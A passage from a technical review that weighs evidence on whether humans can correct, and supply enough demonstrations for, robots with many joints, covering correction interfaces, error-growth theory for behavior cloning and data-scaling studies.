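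The jobs also interfere with each other. When two tasks compete for a person's attention, the second is delayed, an effect called the *psychological refractory period*. *Artificial Stupidity* lists it alongside the *attentional blink*, in which noticing one thing makes people briefly miss the next. A supervisor working out how to save the eraser is therefore slower to see that the robot is also losing its balance. The supervisor and operator in *ROVE* divide these jobs, but handing over control also takes time. Some training methods explicitly compensate for human delay.

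### One person and several robots

If a robot needs help only occasionally, its supervisor has time for others. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate. The idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, who measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, the time it can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. With NT for neglect time and IT for the *interaction time* that a person then needs to set it right,

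fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Suppose a robot can wipe boards by itself for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention (its interaction time). It takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can run five such robots, a fan-out of 75 / 15 = 5. Halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds would raise the fan-out to 9. HG-DAgger requires the person to watch continuously, so the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1, however few corrections the robot needs. *ROVE* uses two people for one robot, so its fan-out is below 1.

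Five is an upper limit, because the formula describes ideal conditions. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010), which draws on work with humanoid soccer robots, points out that the formula ignores false alarms and assumes the operator switches from one robot to the next in turn. If each of the board-wiping robots also raised one false alarm per 75-second cycle, and the operator took 5 seconds to dismiss it, each robot would need 20 seconds of attention per cycle and one person could manage only three.

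The formula also assumes that robots can wait. An operator who attends to five robots in turn, for 15 seconds each, returns to each one a minute after leaving it. A driverless taxi can often stop and wait for remote assistance, but a humanoid that starts to fall will hit the floor long before the operator returns to it.

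## Human corrections on robots with many joints

Measurements of attention and reaction time make premise 2 plausible, but a more direct test is to let people take over robots mid-task and see whether the robots learn from the corrections. Robots with a handful of controls do learn from them, but with 50 or more controls, the results depend heavily on the operator's equipment and on how the training handles clumsy corrections.

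### Corrections with two numbers and with six

In the driving simulator of Cai and colleagues, which shows the car's predicted path for the next second, people corrected only steering and acceleration. Training then uses each correction several times. It assumes that the person's action a⁺ would also have been better than the policy's own action a⁻ at the next four points on the predicted path. At each such point s, it reduces

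−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed constant. The expression shrinks as the policy comes to favour the person's action over its own. Four points worked best, because further along the path the person would probably do something different.

Training took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, and the person was in control for 2,900 of those steps. The policy then completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best earlier method and 95% for a human driver. A policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving completed none.

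Cai and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, using six numbers per command, and fitted a ring over a peg, using seven. A neural network trained for 20 million steps, rather than a person, corrected the arm by taking over whenever the predicted reward fell too low. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since experiments with people are slow and vary widely between trials. But a network produces seven numbers as easily as two, so the arm experiments provide no evidence about premise 2.

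People did correct real arms in the work of Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, takes corrections from a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists. For most tasks each arm's command has six numbers, three for how fast the gripper should move and three for how fast it should turn, and a controller underneath works out the joints. Training goes as follows:

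1. The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times. Separate recordings of successes and failures train a network to recognise when the task is complete.
2. The robot practises by reinforcement learning and receives a reward whenever that network recognises a success.
3. The operator watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from.
4. Each training batch draws half its data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything the robot has done during practice.

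Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks, and six hours for fitting a timing belt with two arms. The trained policies succeeded in every test trial, on tasks such as pressing a memory card into a computer and assembling a shelf. Policies trained only to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and were slower. Those policies also didn't learn from their own attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the corrections.

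Luo and colleagues used no live corrections for one task, in which the robot had to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. They judged it impractical for a person to step in during such a fast movement, so they recorded 30 demonstrations instead.

### Fifty numbers and two operators

The humanoid in *ROVE* erases a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. When an operator in a motion-capture suit takes over, the recording of the attempt has three stages. During the *rollout*, the robot acts alone. During *adaptation*, the operator has control but is still getting used to the robot's posture, and even highly skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or carry on from a bad position. *Recovery* begins once the operator is clearly making progress and lasts until the task is done.

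HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate everything the operator does after taking over. On both tasks, the resulting policy performed worse than the one it started from, which had been trained only on demonstrations. The new policy often moved hesitantly, which the researchers attribute to copying the operators' poor corrections.

Their own method tries to tell good stretches from bad ones:

1. Every step of a recording costs one point. A failure costs 500, and so does the end of the adaptation stage, which makes everything that led up to the rescue look bad.
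2. A network learns the *value* V(s) of a situation, meaning the score that the robot can still expect from there. With a clean run ahead, this is roughly minus the number of steps left.
3. For each stretch of 16 commands without a penalty, the software computes the *advantage*, V(after) − V(before) − 16.
4. It labels the best 30% of stretches as good and the rest as poor. The policy trains on all of them with the label as an extra input, and when it runs, the software pushes its output towards what it would do under the "good" label.

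If the robot ends a stretch 40 steps closer to finishing, the advantage is 40 − 16 = 24. If the operator hesitates and the robot gets no closer, the advantage is −16, and the policy learns that stretch as an example of poor behaviour.

The value network is also deliberately optimistic. When an outcome is better than the current estimate, the error has a weight of 0.7, and when it is worse, 0.3. Suppose that operators rescued the robot from the same position twice, once in 100 steps and once in 300. An ordinary average would value the position at −200, but the weighted estimate is

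0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−300) = −160,

which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Since the network judges situations and not joint commands, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 of these per task, half of them failures.

The starting policies had trained on 225 demonstrations for the whiteboard and 220 for the toaster. Each of three rounds then added 69 to 104 new attempts, some with takeovers. Success rose from 45.0% (9 of 20 trials) to 80.0% (16 of 20) on the whiteboard, and from 56.7% (17 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30) on the toaster. More demonstrations alone also helped, but the resulting policies rarely recovered from a mistake the way the corrected ones did.

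The researchers also checked whether it matters where the adaptation stage ends. In a version that looked 50 commands ahead instead of 16, the robot cleaned the board in 65% of trials. When they moved the penalty to the moment of takeover, so that the operator's fumbling counted as part of the recovery, the rate fell to 50%, a difference of only three boards with 20 trials each.

These results support a weaker claim than premise 2. Operators finished the tasks from bad starting positions, so people can correct 50 numbers at once. But it took two people and a motion-capture suit, and the first part of each correction was poor enough to spoil the training unless software discounted it. The number of joints only partly explains these difficulties. The operators also could not feel what the robot was touching, the retargeting was imperfect, and the robot's joints had limits that theirs did not.

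Some of the takeovers also had little to do with joints. In the whiteboard task, the supervisor typically called for a takeover when the robot was about to fumble the eraser, was moving it away from the writing, or had left the board half clean. A supervisor could tell the robot to wipe further to the left with much simpler equipment than a motion-capture suit.

### The jump at takeover

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against premise 2, attributing much of the trouble to the handover of control. The robot has two arms with seven joints each and two hands with 21 degrees of freedom each, for a total of 56. The operator wears gloves that track the fingers, with virtual-reality controllers on the back to track the wrists, and presses a foot pedal to take over.

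If a robot is holding an electric drill and the operator presses the pedal with an open hand, ordinary retargeting makes the robot's hand copy the operator's immediately, and the drill falls. Li and colleagues call this a *gesture jump*. Operators can try to match the robot's pose beforehand, as they do in *ROVE*, but matching every finger is difficult.

Their remedy is to copy how the operator's hand moves and ignore the pose it started in. Write v(t) for the line from the wrist to a fingertip at time t, and t₀ for the moment of takeover. After adjusting for the size of the hand, the software looks for robot finger positions such that

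v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_human(t) − v_human(t₀).

At the moment of takeover, the measured movement of both the operator's hand and the robot's hand is zero, so the robot's hand stays where it is. If the operator then bends a finger by a centimetre, the robot's finger bends by about a centimetre from its current position. The software also keeps the thumb and fingertips lined up for pinching, prevents the fingers from colliding and penalises sudden movements.

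For the arms, the software adds the operator's wrist movement to the policy's planned movement. When the operator holds still, the added movement fades and the policy's plan continues. The operator can dominate the combined movement, which Li and colleagues call *full takeover*, or make small adjustments while the policy controls most of it, which they call *copilot* mode.

Two operators tested takeovers while the robot held a drill or a bread clip, with 30 takeovers per object for each method. Switching directly to the operator's hand pose often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger. With the new method, the robot kept its grip nearly every time. The method also reduced the sudden change in finger commands by 99.8% for the bread clip and 99% for the drill.

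The same two people then worked through the interface with no policy involved, in ten trials per task:

| | Direct retargeting | Relative retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting small parts: average time | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Sorting small parts: failed grasps, all trials | 8 | 1 |
| Picking up the drill: average time | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
| Picking up the drill: trigger pressed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

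The drill's trigger was harder to press because the operator's finger and the robot's finger no longer had quite the same pose, and the operator could not compensate by touch. Starting from the robot's current pose is not enough by itself. Two simpler methods that also do this took 57 and 68 seconds to sort the parts, longer than direct retargeting, because the fingertips drifted out of alignment.

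Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether the corrections improve the policy. They began with a policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations of three long tasks, such as taking an assembly apart with the drill. They then trained it further on the old data mixed with one hour of either new demonstrations, full-takeover recordings or copilot recordings. New demonstrations helped little. Both kinds of correction helped more, and copilot recordings generally helped most. On average, policies trained with corrections scored 19% higher than those trained on demonstrations alone.

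This is a strong result for action-level intervention, because the robot has more degrees of freedom than the humanoid in *ROVE* and learned simply by imitating the recordings. The same kind of imitation had made that humanoid worse. A smoother takeover may explain the difference, but so may the 20 hours of demonstrations, or that Li and colleagues' operators did not have to control a waist or head. Neither group tried the other's remedy, though Li and colleagues suspect that their recordings contain poor recoveries and panicky movements, and suggest filtering them.

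The evidence is also thin, with only two operators and each score averaged over ten attempts. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on corrections made through direct retargeting, so nobody knows how much the smooth takeover contributed to the learning. Corrections could have beaten demonstrations simply because they cover the situations the policy ends up in, which is why DAgger works in a racing game. And in copilot mode, most of the movement still comes from the policy, so the operator does not really supply 56 numbers.

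### Fewer controls

If having many joints makes corrections poor, people should correct much better with fewer controls. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) gave eight people only four controls: the gripper's movement in three directions, and a button to open or close it. The researchers left out rotation to make it easier to step in quickly and consistently. The participants, who all had some experience of operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks.

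Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by estimating how many steps the robot would need to finish after taking it, then dividing by the number it would need after the best possible action. A perfect action therefore scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. If the best action would leave ten steps to go, a correction with the average score would leave about 32. In 30% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took over.

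Some of this gap may reflect a difference in strategy. The estimates come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which may grasp an object from the right where a person would grasp it from the left. But corrections were clearly worse than demonstrations by the same measure, even with an interface much simpler than a motion-capture suit, so the poor corrections on the 50-dimensional humanoid can't be due only to its number of dimensions. A person taking over starts from a position the robot got into, usually a bad one. The participants tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, rather than at the first wrong action.

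Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use a correction mainly as a hint about where to explore. The robot learns by reinforcement learning and receives a small bonus b for each step that a person corrected. A simple version of this goes badly wrong, because situations just before a takeover lead to the bonus and so begin to look attractive, although they are the ones in which the robot was failing. To prevent this, the software keeps two estimates of how good an action is. The first, Q_task, ignores the bonus. The second, which guides the policy, aims at

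reward + b + γ · Q_task(next situation and action),

where γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus then stays with the corrected step and doesn't spread back to the mistake before it. As the robot improves and people step in less, the bonus matters less too.

On three tasks with a real arm, all with the same supervisor, this method had success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods and required nearly 30% less human effort. It was also tested on two tasks with a pair of arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven of ten trials, compared with three.

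But for the two-armed tasks, the researchers dropped the four-control interface. The supervisor moved a second pair of arms, and the robot's arms copied them joint by joint. The coffee-bean task made this change unavoidable, because pouring from a test tube requires tilting it, which the four controls didn't allow. Removing controls makes corrections easier to give only when the task doesn't need those controls.

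### Trusting some joints more than others

A person who takes over a whole arm usually means to change only part of what it is doing. Someone lining up a plug may care a lot about the shoulder and hardly at all about the wrist's rotation, but the recording contains a number for every joint. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how people corrected a two-armed robot that had to plug in a phone charger. The spread of the corrections differed about threefold between the joints of one arm, and was smallest at the second joint and largest at the seventh.

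Their method leaves the original vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a smaller policy to adjust its output. A separate network learns from the recorded corrections and predicts two things for each number in the command: the value âᵢ that a person would choose, and the spread σᵢ of people's choices. Training then limits

ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where D is how many numbers there are and aᵢ is what the adjusted policy does. If people's corrections vary three times as much at one joint as at another, the same departure from them counts one ninth as much there. The policy has to follow people closely where they agree, and elsewhere reinforcement learning is freer to find something better.

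Across three real tasks and one simulated one, the robot succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average. An earlier method that uses corrections without distinguishing between joints reached 57.5% with the same amount of data. People had to control the robot for 30.5% of the training steps instead of 49.0%. The largest gain was in hanging a snack packet on a rack by the hole in its packaging. The original model never succeeded at this, the earlier method succeeded in 21.7% of trials, and the new one in 85%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the joint-by-joint limit with a single overall limit, the robot did much worse at hanging the packet but just as well at plugging in the charger.

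These tasks provide little evidence about robots with dozens of joints. The packet task has eight numbers per command. The charger task has 16, but people corrected only the seven joints of one arm, and the software held the other nine numbers at the original model's values. The idea should matter more on a humanoid, where most joints are irrelevant to most corrections. However, an operator fixing a humanoid's grip on an eraser will rarely correct its knees, and Zhao and colleagues say the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

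### Letting software take over

If corrections are hard to give, another option is to have software give most of them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system that watches a robot arm while it practises and takes control when it stops getting anywhere:

1. A network predicts what the current action will lead to, and from this estimates how close the robot is to finishing.
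2. The software compares recent progress with the progress it would expect, adds up the shortfall over several steps, and multiplies it by how much of the task remains. One bad moment therefore isn't enough to trigger a takeover.
3. When the total gets too high, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a good position that the robot reached afterwards.
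4. A recovery policy steers the robot towards that position, and practice continues.

Deng and colleagues compared ordinary HIL-SERL with a version that had this addition on five single-arm tasks, with 20 trials per task. With the addition, people controlled the arm for 14.6% of the training steps instead of 34.3%, and final success rose from 81% to 88%. But because the memory consists of earlier interventions, the recovery policy is less dependable for new failures.

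The networks behind these takeovers also stay the same while the robot improves, so they can interrupt a policy that no longer needs help. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training what should control the robot. It can leave the policy alone, guide the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program that combines basic movements, such as gripping and holding, using the estimated positions of the objects. It periodically lets the policy run without help to measure its progress. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

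With Lin and colleagues' method, people controlled the arm for an average of 0.77% of training steps across five tasks, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. The robot still needed intervention on 56% of steps, but nearly all of it was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the program of basic movements on two of the tasks, the robot never succeeded at either.

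The 0.77% figure counts only the steps in which a person controlled the robot and excludes time spent watching. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety measure, and a person who has to act in fewer than one step in a hundred is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a dial for rare signals. Both systems also ran on a single arm with a gripper, which people corrected with a SpaceMouse. On a humanoid, someone would first have to supply either the whole-body recoveries that fill the memory or the demonstration and program that replace the memory.

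## How the need for demonstrations grows with dimension

A robot usually needs recorded demonstrations before a person can begin correcting it. Premise 3 is that the number of demonstrations a policy needs grows with the dimension of its action space. If the growth is exponential, as *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* claims, no improvement in equipment could make it practical to record enough demonstrations for a humanoid. However, the usual argument for exponential growth doesn't apply to imitation.

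### Ten to the power of fifty

Suppose every number in a command lies between 0 and 1, and a learner needs an example within about 0.1 of any command it might have to give. If we divide each axis into ten equal parts, a car with two controls has 10 × 10 = 100 cells that each need an example, a robot with three controls has 1,000, and a robot with d controls has 10ᵈ. The whiteboard robot has 10⁵⁰. Someone who had filled a million cells a second since the Big Bang would have filled only about 4 × 10²³. The number of pieces needed to cover a space at a given resolution is called its *covering number*, and its exponential growth with dimension is one form of the *curse of dimensionality*.

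The arithmetic correctly counts the possible commands, but a cloned policy doesn't have to try them out. It has to predict what the person would do in a given situation. Each moment of a recording pairs one situation with the complete command, all 50 numbers of it, so nobody needs to demonstrate the commands the person didn't choose.

Demonstrations only need to cover the situations the policy gets into. A robot wiping a board never raises its foot to its head, so nobody needs to record what to do from that pose. Heng and colleagues' humanoid learned to hang up a towel from about an hour of recording, even though each action had 75 numbers. This would have been impossible if every extra number had multiplied the data needed by ten.

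### What goes in and what comes out

A policy takes in p numbers that describe the situation and puts out d numbers that form the command. The two counts affect learning very differently. A standard result in statistics concerns functions without sudden jumps, learned from n noisy examples. In the worst case, even the best method's squared error falls only as fast as

n^(−2/(2+p)).

With p inputs, halving the error requires 2^((2+p)/2) times as many examples. That is 4 times as many for two inputs, 64 times for ten, and about 67 million times for 50.

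The number of outputs, d, isn't in the exponent. The same recordings can be used for every joint, so each of 50 joints can be as accurate as each of two. But the errors add up, and going from two outputs to 50 multiplies the total squared error by 25. The total can matter because small errors at the shoulder and elbow both move the hand. Bringing it back down takes more data, and a lot more if p is large. Still, for a fixed number of inputs, the data needed grows as a power of d, which is far slower than 10ᵈ.

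Extra joints can still increase the number of demonstrations needed, because they add inputs. A robot with 50 joints has 50 angles and 50 speeds to observe, as well as its camera images. The formula describes the worst case, in which situations are spread over the whole p-dimensional space and the function can be any continuous function. If it applied directly to all of these inputs, a humanoid would need impractically many demonstrations. Because joints move together, real situations fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the effective dimension is low.

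Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when a new joint brings new kinds of situations. An arm bolted to a table always starts from the same place, but a humanoid can stand too near the whiteboard, too far from it or at an angle, so someone has to demonstrate wiping from enough of these positions. However, a wheeled base with only three controls would create much the same problem.

### Searching for the command

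The count of 10⁵⁰ is more relevant to a robot that learns from scores alone. For example, a lock with 50 dials, each with ten positions, has 10⁵⁰ combinations. A teacher who knows the right one can show it once, but a learner told only whether the lock opened may need to try them all. If the learner were also told how many dials were correct, it could turn one dial at a time and finish in fewer than 500 tries.

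Robot scores usually fall between these extremes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that imitation removes the need for exploration, which is one reason people often prefer it to reinforcement learning. For the same reason, Sferrazza and colleagues' result for a walking humanoid doesn't apply to behavior cloning.

### How errors build up over a task

Robots with more joints might also need more demonstrations if a cloned policy drifted more as dimension increased. Most of the theory concerns how drift grows with the task's length, T, which is 1,800 steps for the whiteboard robot.

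Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation from the expert's own runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues give the bound

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The square arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 1 in 10,000, the whiteboard robot could lose 1,800² / 10,000 = 324 of its 1,800 steps. For some tasks, the number of lost steps does grow with the square of T.

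For DAgger, the extra loss is about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most about 5, and the same ε gives 5 × 1,800 / 10,000 = 0.9 steps. The guarantee needs on the order of uT rounds of data collection, which would be thousands here, although the kart in the DAgger experiment needed only 15. If one wrong action makes the robot fall over, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

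Neither bound contains the dimension of the action space. The dimension could still affect ε, but ε is a poor measure for a robot with continuous joints because it counts any difference from the person's action as a mistake, even an elbow angle of 31.26 degrees instead of 31.27. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner given n exact examples of a function with one input and one output can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still have ε = 1.

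### When cloning escapes the penalty

Foster and colleagues show that the T² penalty often comes from the way the policy is trained and analysed. They study cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

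expert's reward − clone's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

R is the largest total reward the task offers, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. T does not appear, so if the robot earns one point for a clean board, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If it can earn a point at every step, R equals T and the penalty is linear in T.

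The proof uses the fact that the clone and the expert visit the same situations until they first disagree. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and a run with a disagreement can lose at most R.

The result assumes that the expert's rule is among the candidates and that the policy uses the same network at every step. With a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the penalty comes back. If the expert is inconsistent, as people are, the error can fall as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

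Dimension affects this bound through the number of candidate policies. If a policy is a table with one action for each of |X| situations, then log|Π| = |X| · log|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With ten settings per joint, a robot with two joints has 100 actions and one with 50 joints has 10⁵⁰, but the natural logarithms of these numbers are 4.6 and 115. The bound therefore grows by a factor of 25, in proportion to the number of joints. It is also directly proportional to the number of situations, without a logarithm, so twice as many situations require twice as many demonstrations.

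Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to keep the total constant, the clone's shortfall did not grow with task length. The walker is the more relevant case because its actions are continuous. However, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that low error, as the proof measures it, is unattainable when a consistent expert takes continuous actions. Rounding each joint to ten settings, as in the table above, avoids that problem but leaves a rounding error that can build up.

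### Exponential drift with continuous actions

With continuous actions, the worst case is much worse than T². Suppose that a small error has pushed the robot's hand a distance x off the demonstrated path, in a direction that no demonstration ever went. Depending on the robot's mechanics, the next error will be either

1.1x + u or −1.1x + u,

where u is the policy's correction. If the first is true, u = −1.1x removes the error completely. If the second is true, the same correction gives −2.2x and more than doubles it. The demonstrations don't show which is true, and for any fixed rule that makes u proportional to x, the error grows by at least 10% a step in one of the two cases.

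The actual proof uses a subtler pair of machines, both of which settle down if left alone. The expert also keeps each of them stable. Even so, some task exists on which the learner's error when it acts is at least proportional to

1.05ᵀ · n^(−s/k),

up to a ceiling. Here k is the number of inputs to the function that the learner has to work out, and s measures how smooth that function is. After 100 steps the first factor is about 131. With s = 2, making up for it takes 131 times as many demonstrations if k is 2, and about 40 billion times as many if k is 10. Task length and input dimension therefore make each other worse. The action dimension equals the state dimension in this construction, so the theorem can't separate their effects, but the function that is hard to learn has only one output.

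This theorem covers policies that are smooth, depend only on the present situation, and have the same randomness everywhere. For machines that are unstable without control, such as a standing humanoid, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the factor becomes 2ᵀ and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case. The proof requires T ≤ ½e^(d/8), where the dimension d is the number of state variables, so it covers a task of 1,800 steps only if there are at least 66 state variables. In a one-dimensional system, several tricks prevent the exponential growth.

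These results describe the worst task in a family, and many robots wipe tables without their errors growing exponentially. However, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult system and found that, during training, the cloned policy predicted held-out expert data more accurately but behaved worse. Random commands outperformed every policy that had learned from the expert.

### Two inexpensive remedies

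*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why two common practices help. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several predicted commands before the policy receives a new observation, as Hu and colleagues' humanoid does. This keeps a faulty policy from reacting to its own errors at every step. If the machine is stable by itself, the errors shrink during each chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error then stays within a constant factor of the error on the expert's data, however long the task.

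Carrying out commands in chunks works when the commands are hand positions that a fast controller tracks, because the controller provides the stability. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. In a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

The other practice is to add small random errors to some of the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, while recording the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show how to return to the path from slightly off it. Mixed with undisturbed recordings, they reduce the growth from exponential to linear in T. In simulation, this matched DAgger without anyone having to watch the learner.

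One step of this proof does multiply the error by the number of action dimensions, so that term would be 25 times as large with fifty joints as with two. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues warn that uniform random disturbances may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots. Shaking every finger of a hand that is holding a drill, for example, seems risky.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with task length T | Where dimension appears |
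|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Ross and colleagues | Any difference counts as a mistake | At most T² | Only through ε |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | The expert can recover cheaply; enough rounds | At most T | Only through ε |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues | Consistent expert, same network at every step, limited total reward | None | Number of candidate policies |
| Stable machine, Simchowitz and colleagues | Smooth policy without memory | Exponential in the worst case | Inputs, in the exponent of n |
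| Unstable machine, Simchowitz and colleagues | Any learner that sees only expert demonstrations | Exponential in the worst case | Needs enough state variables |
| Chunking, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues | Stable machine, long enough chunks | None | Not explicit |
| Disturbed demonstrations, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues | Smooth machine that the expert keeps stable | At most T | Actions, as a multiplying factor |

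None of these results contains a factor like 10ᵈ, where d is the number of joint commands. They suggest that a few recordings from slightly off the path can help more than many perfect ones. This fits the finding that an hour of corrections improved Li and colleagues' robot more than an hour of new demonstrations.

### What happens when people collect more data

Theory does not establish how many demonstrations a real robot needs. An early large experiment, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), used a hand-held gripper to record over 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 robot trials. The main tasks were pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

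One study varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately. The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of different rooms and objects. More demonstrations in the same room with the same object soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations of room and object, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per combination. Four people then collected data this way in an afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data.

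This is to be expected if demonstrations have to cover situations. But it is weak evidence about controlling 50 joints, because the robot had a single gripper and the researchers expected dexterous tasks to need more demonstrations.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied robot hands with 22 joints each. Robots couldn't provide enough data, so the researchers trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people. Software estimated the motion of the wrists and fingers and converted the finger positions into joint angles for the robot hand. The model then learned five tasks on a two-armed robot, including sorting cards, using tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations on that robot, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

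With 1,000 hours of human video, the robot's average task completion score was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71, and there was no sign of levelling off. The error in predicting human movements followed an almost perfect straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D.

Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, by about 0.002 each time the data doubles. This trend can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at about three million hours.

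*Motus2* (2026) found a similar trend with video from pairs of cameras. As the data grew from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting human actions on new recordings fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours, and models trained on less data stopped improving sooner. The experiment measured only predictions of human movement, so it doesn't show whether robot performance would improve in the same way.

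Under a logarithmic trend, more data keeps helping, even with 22-joint hands, but each equal improvement takes twice as much additional data as the last. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, arguing that robot learning has not yet shown a scaling law as reliable as those for language and vision, which they attribute to the high cost of physical data and the limits of simulation. They also say that extra hand joints require better demonstrations, which could make supervision harder even if the number needed stayed the same.

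### The same task with more dimensions

None of these scaling studies shows how the need for data changes with the number of joints. A direct test would be to teach the same task with, say, 10, 25 and 50 commands, using several amounts of data for each. The closest experiments either change the dimension but not the amount of data, or change something else as well.

Hu and colleagues compared 32-number and 81-number commands at only one dataset size, so their comparison can't show how many more demonstrations the larger command would have needed to perform as well as the smaller one.

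Zheng and colleagues varied what their model had to predict while it learned from human video. One version predicted only the motion of the wrists, another the wrists and fingertips, and the third the wrists and all 22 joints of each hand. The robot and its final tasks stayed the same. The wrist-only version did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. The fingertip version was less reliable than the version with all the joints, because small errors in fingertip position could turn into implausible joint angles. The version with all the joints was the most consistent, which suggests that extra outputs were not the main obstacle.

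*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a Xiaomi study that compared robotic hands across 1,827 factory procedures. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had stable-grasp success rates 15 to 38% higher than hands with 6 to 15, with little further benefit beyond 23. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and Xiaomi sells a 21-joint hand. Still, the result suggests that extra joints can make a task easier, in which case the robot might need fewer demonstrations.

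Comparing separate projects is less reliable, but they used surprisingly similar numbers of demonstrations. The gripper needed about 50 for each combination of room and object. Zheng and colleagues used 100 per task for two 22-joint hands, Heng and colleagues recorded 60 for actions with 75 numbers, and the humanoid in *ROVE* started with about 220 for commands with 50 numbers. These projects differed in their tasks, their success rates and how much their models had learned beforehand, so the figures can't establish a growth rate. But they make it very hard to believe that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of commands.

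### Recording people instead of robots

Premise 3 could still hold in a weaker form if a robot needs more demonstrations than people have time to record. This depends partly on how quickly people can record them. Teleoperating a humanoid is slow, and Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Human-as-Humanoid*. Their robot is an upper body with 60 commands: 14 for the arms, 40 for the hands, three for the neck and three for the waist. Its proportions are close to an average man's, with the same hand length and a reach less than 2 cm longer.

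A person performs the task with their own hands, wearing a camera on the head while other cameras watch from outside. The conversion to robot data has four steps:

1. Software finds the person in the outside video and follows them from frame to frame.
2. It reconstructs the pose of the upper body and hands.
3. It smooths the motion and lines it up with the robot's frame of reference.
4. It works out all 60 joint angles, beginning with the hands and continuing with the arms, then the neck and waist.

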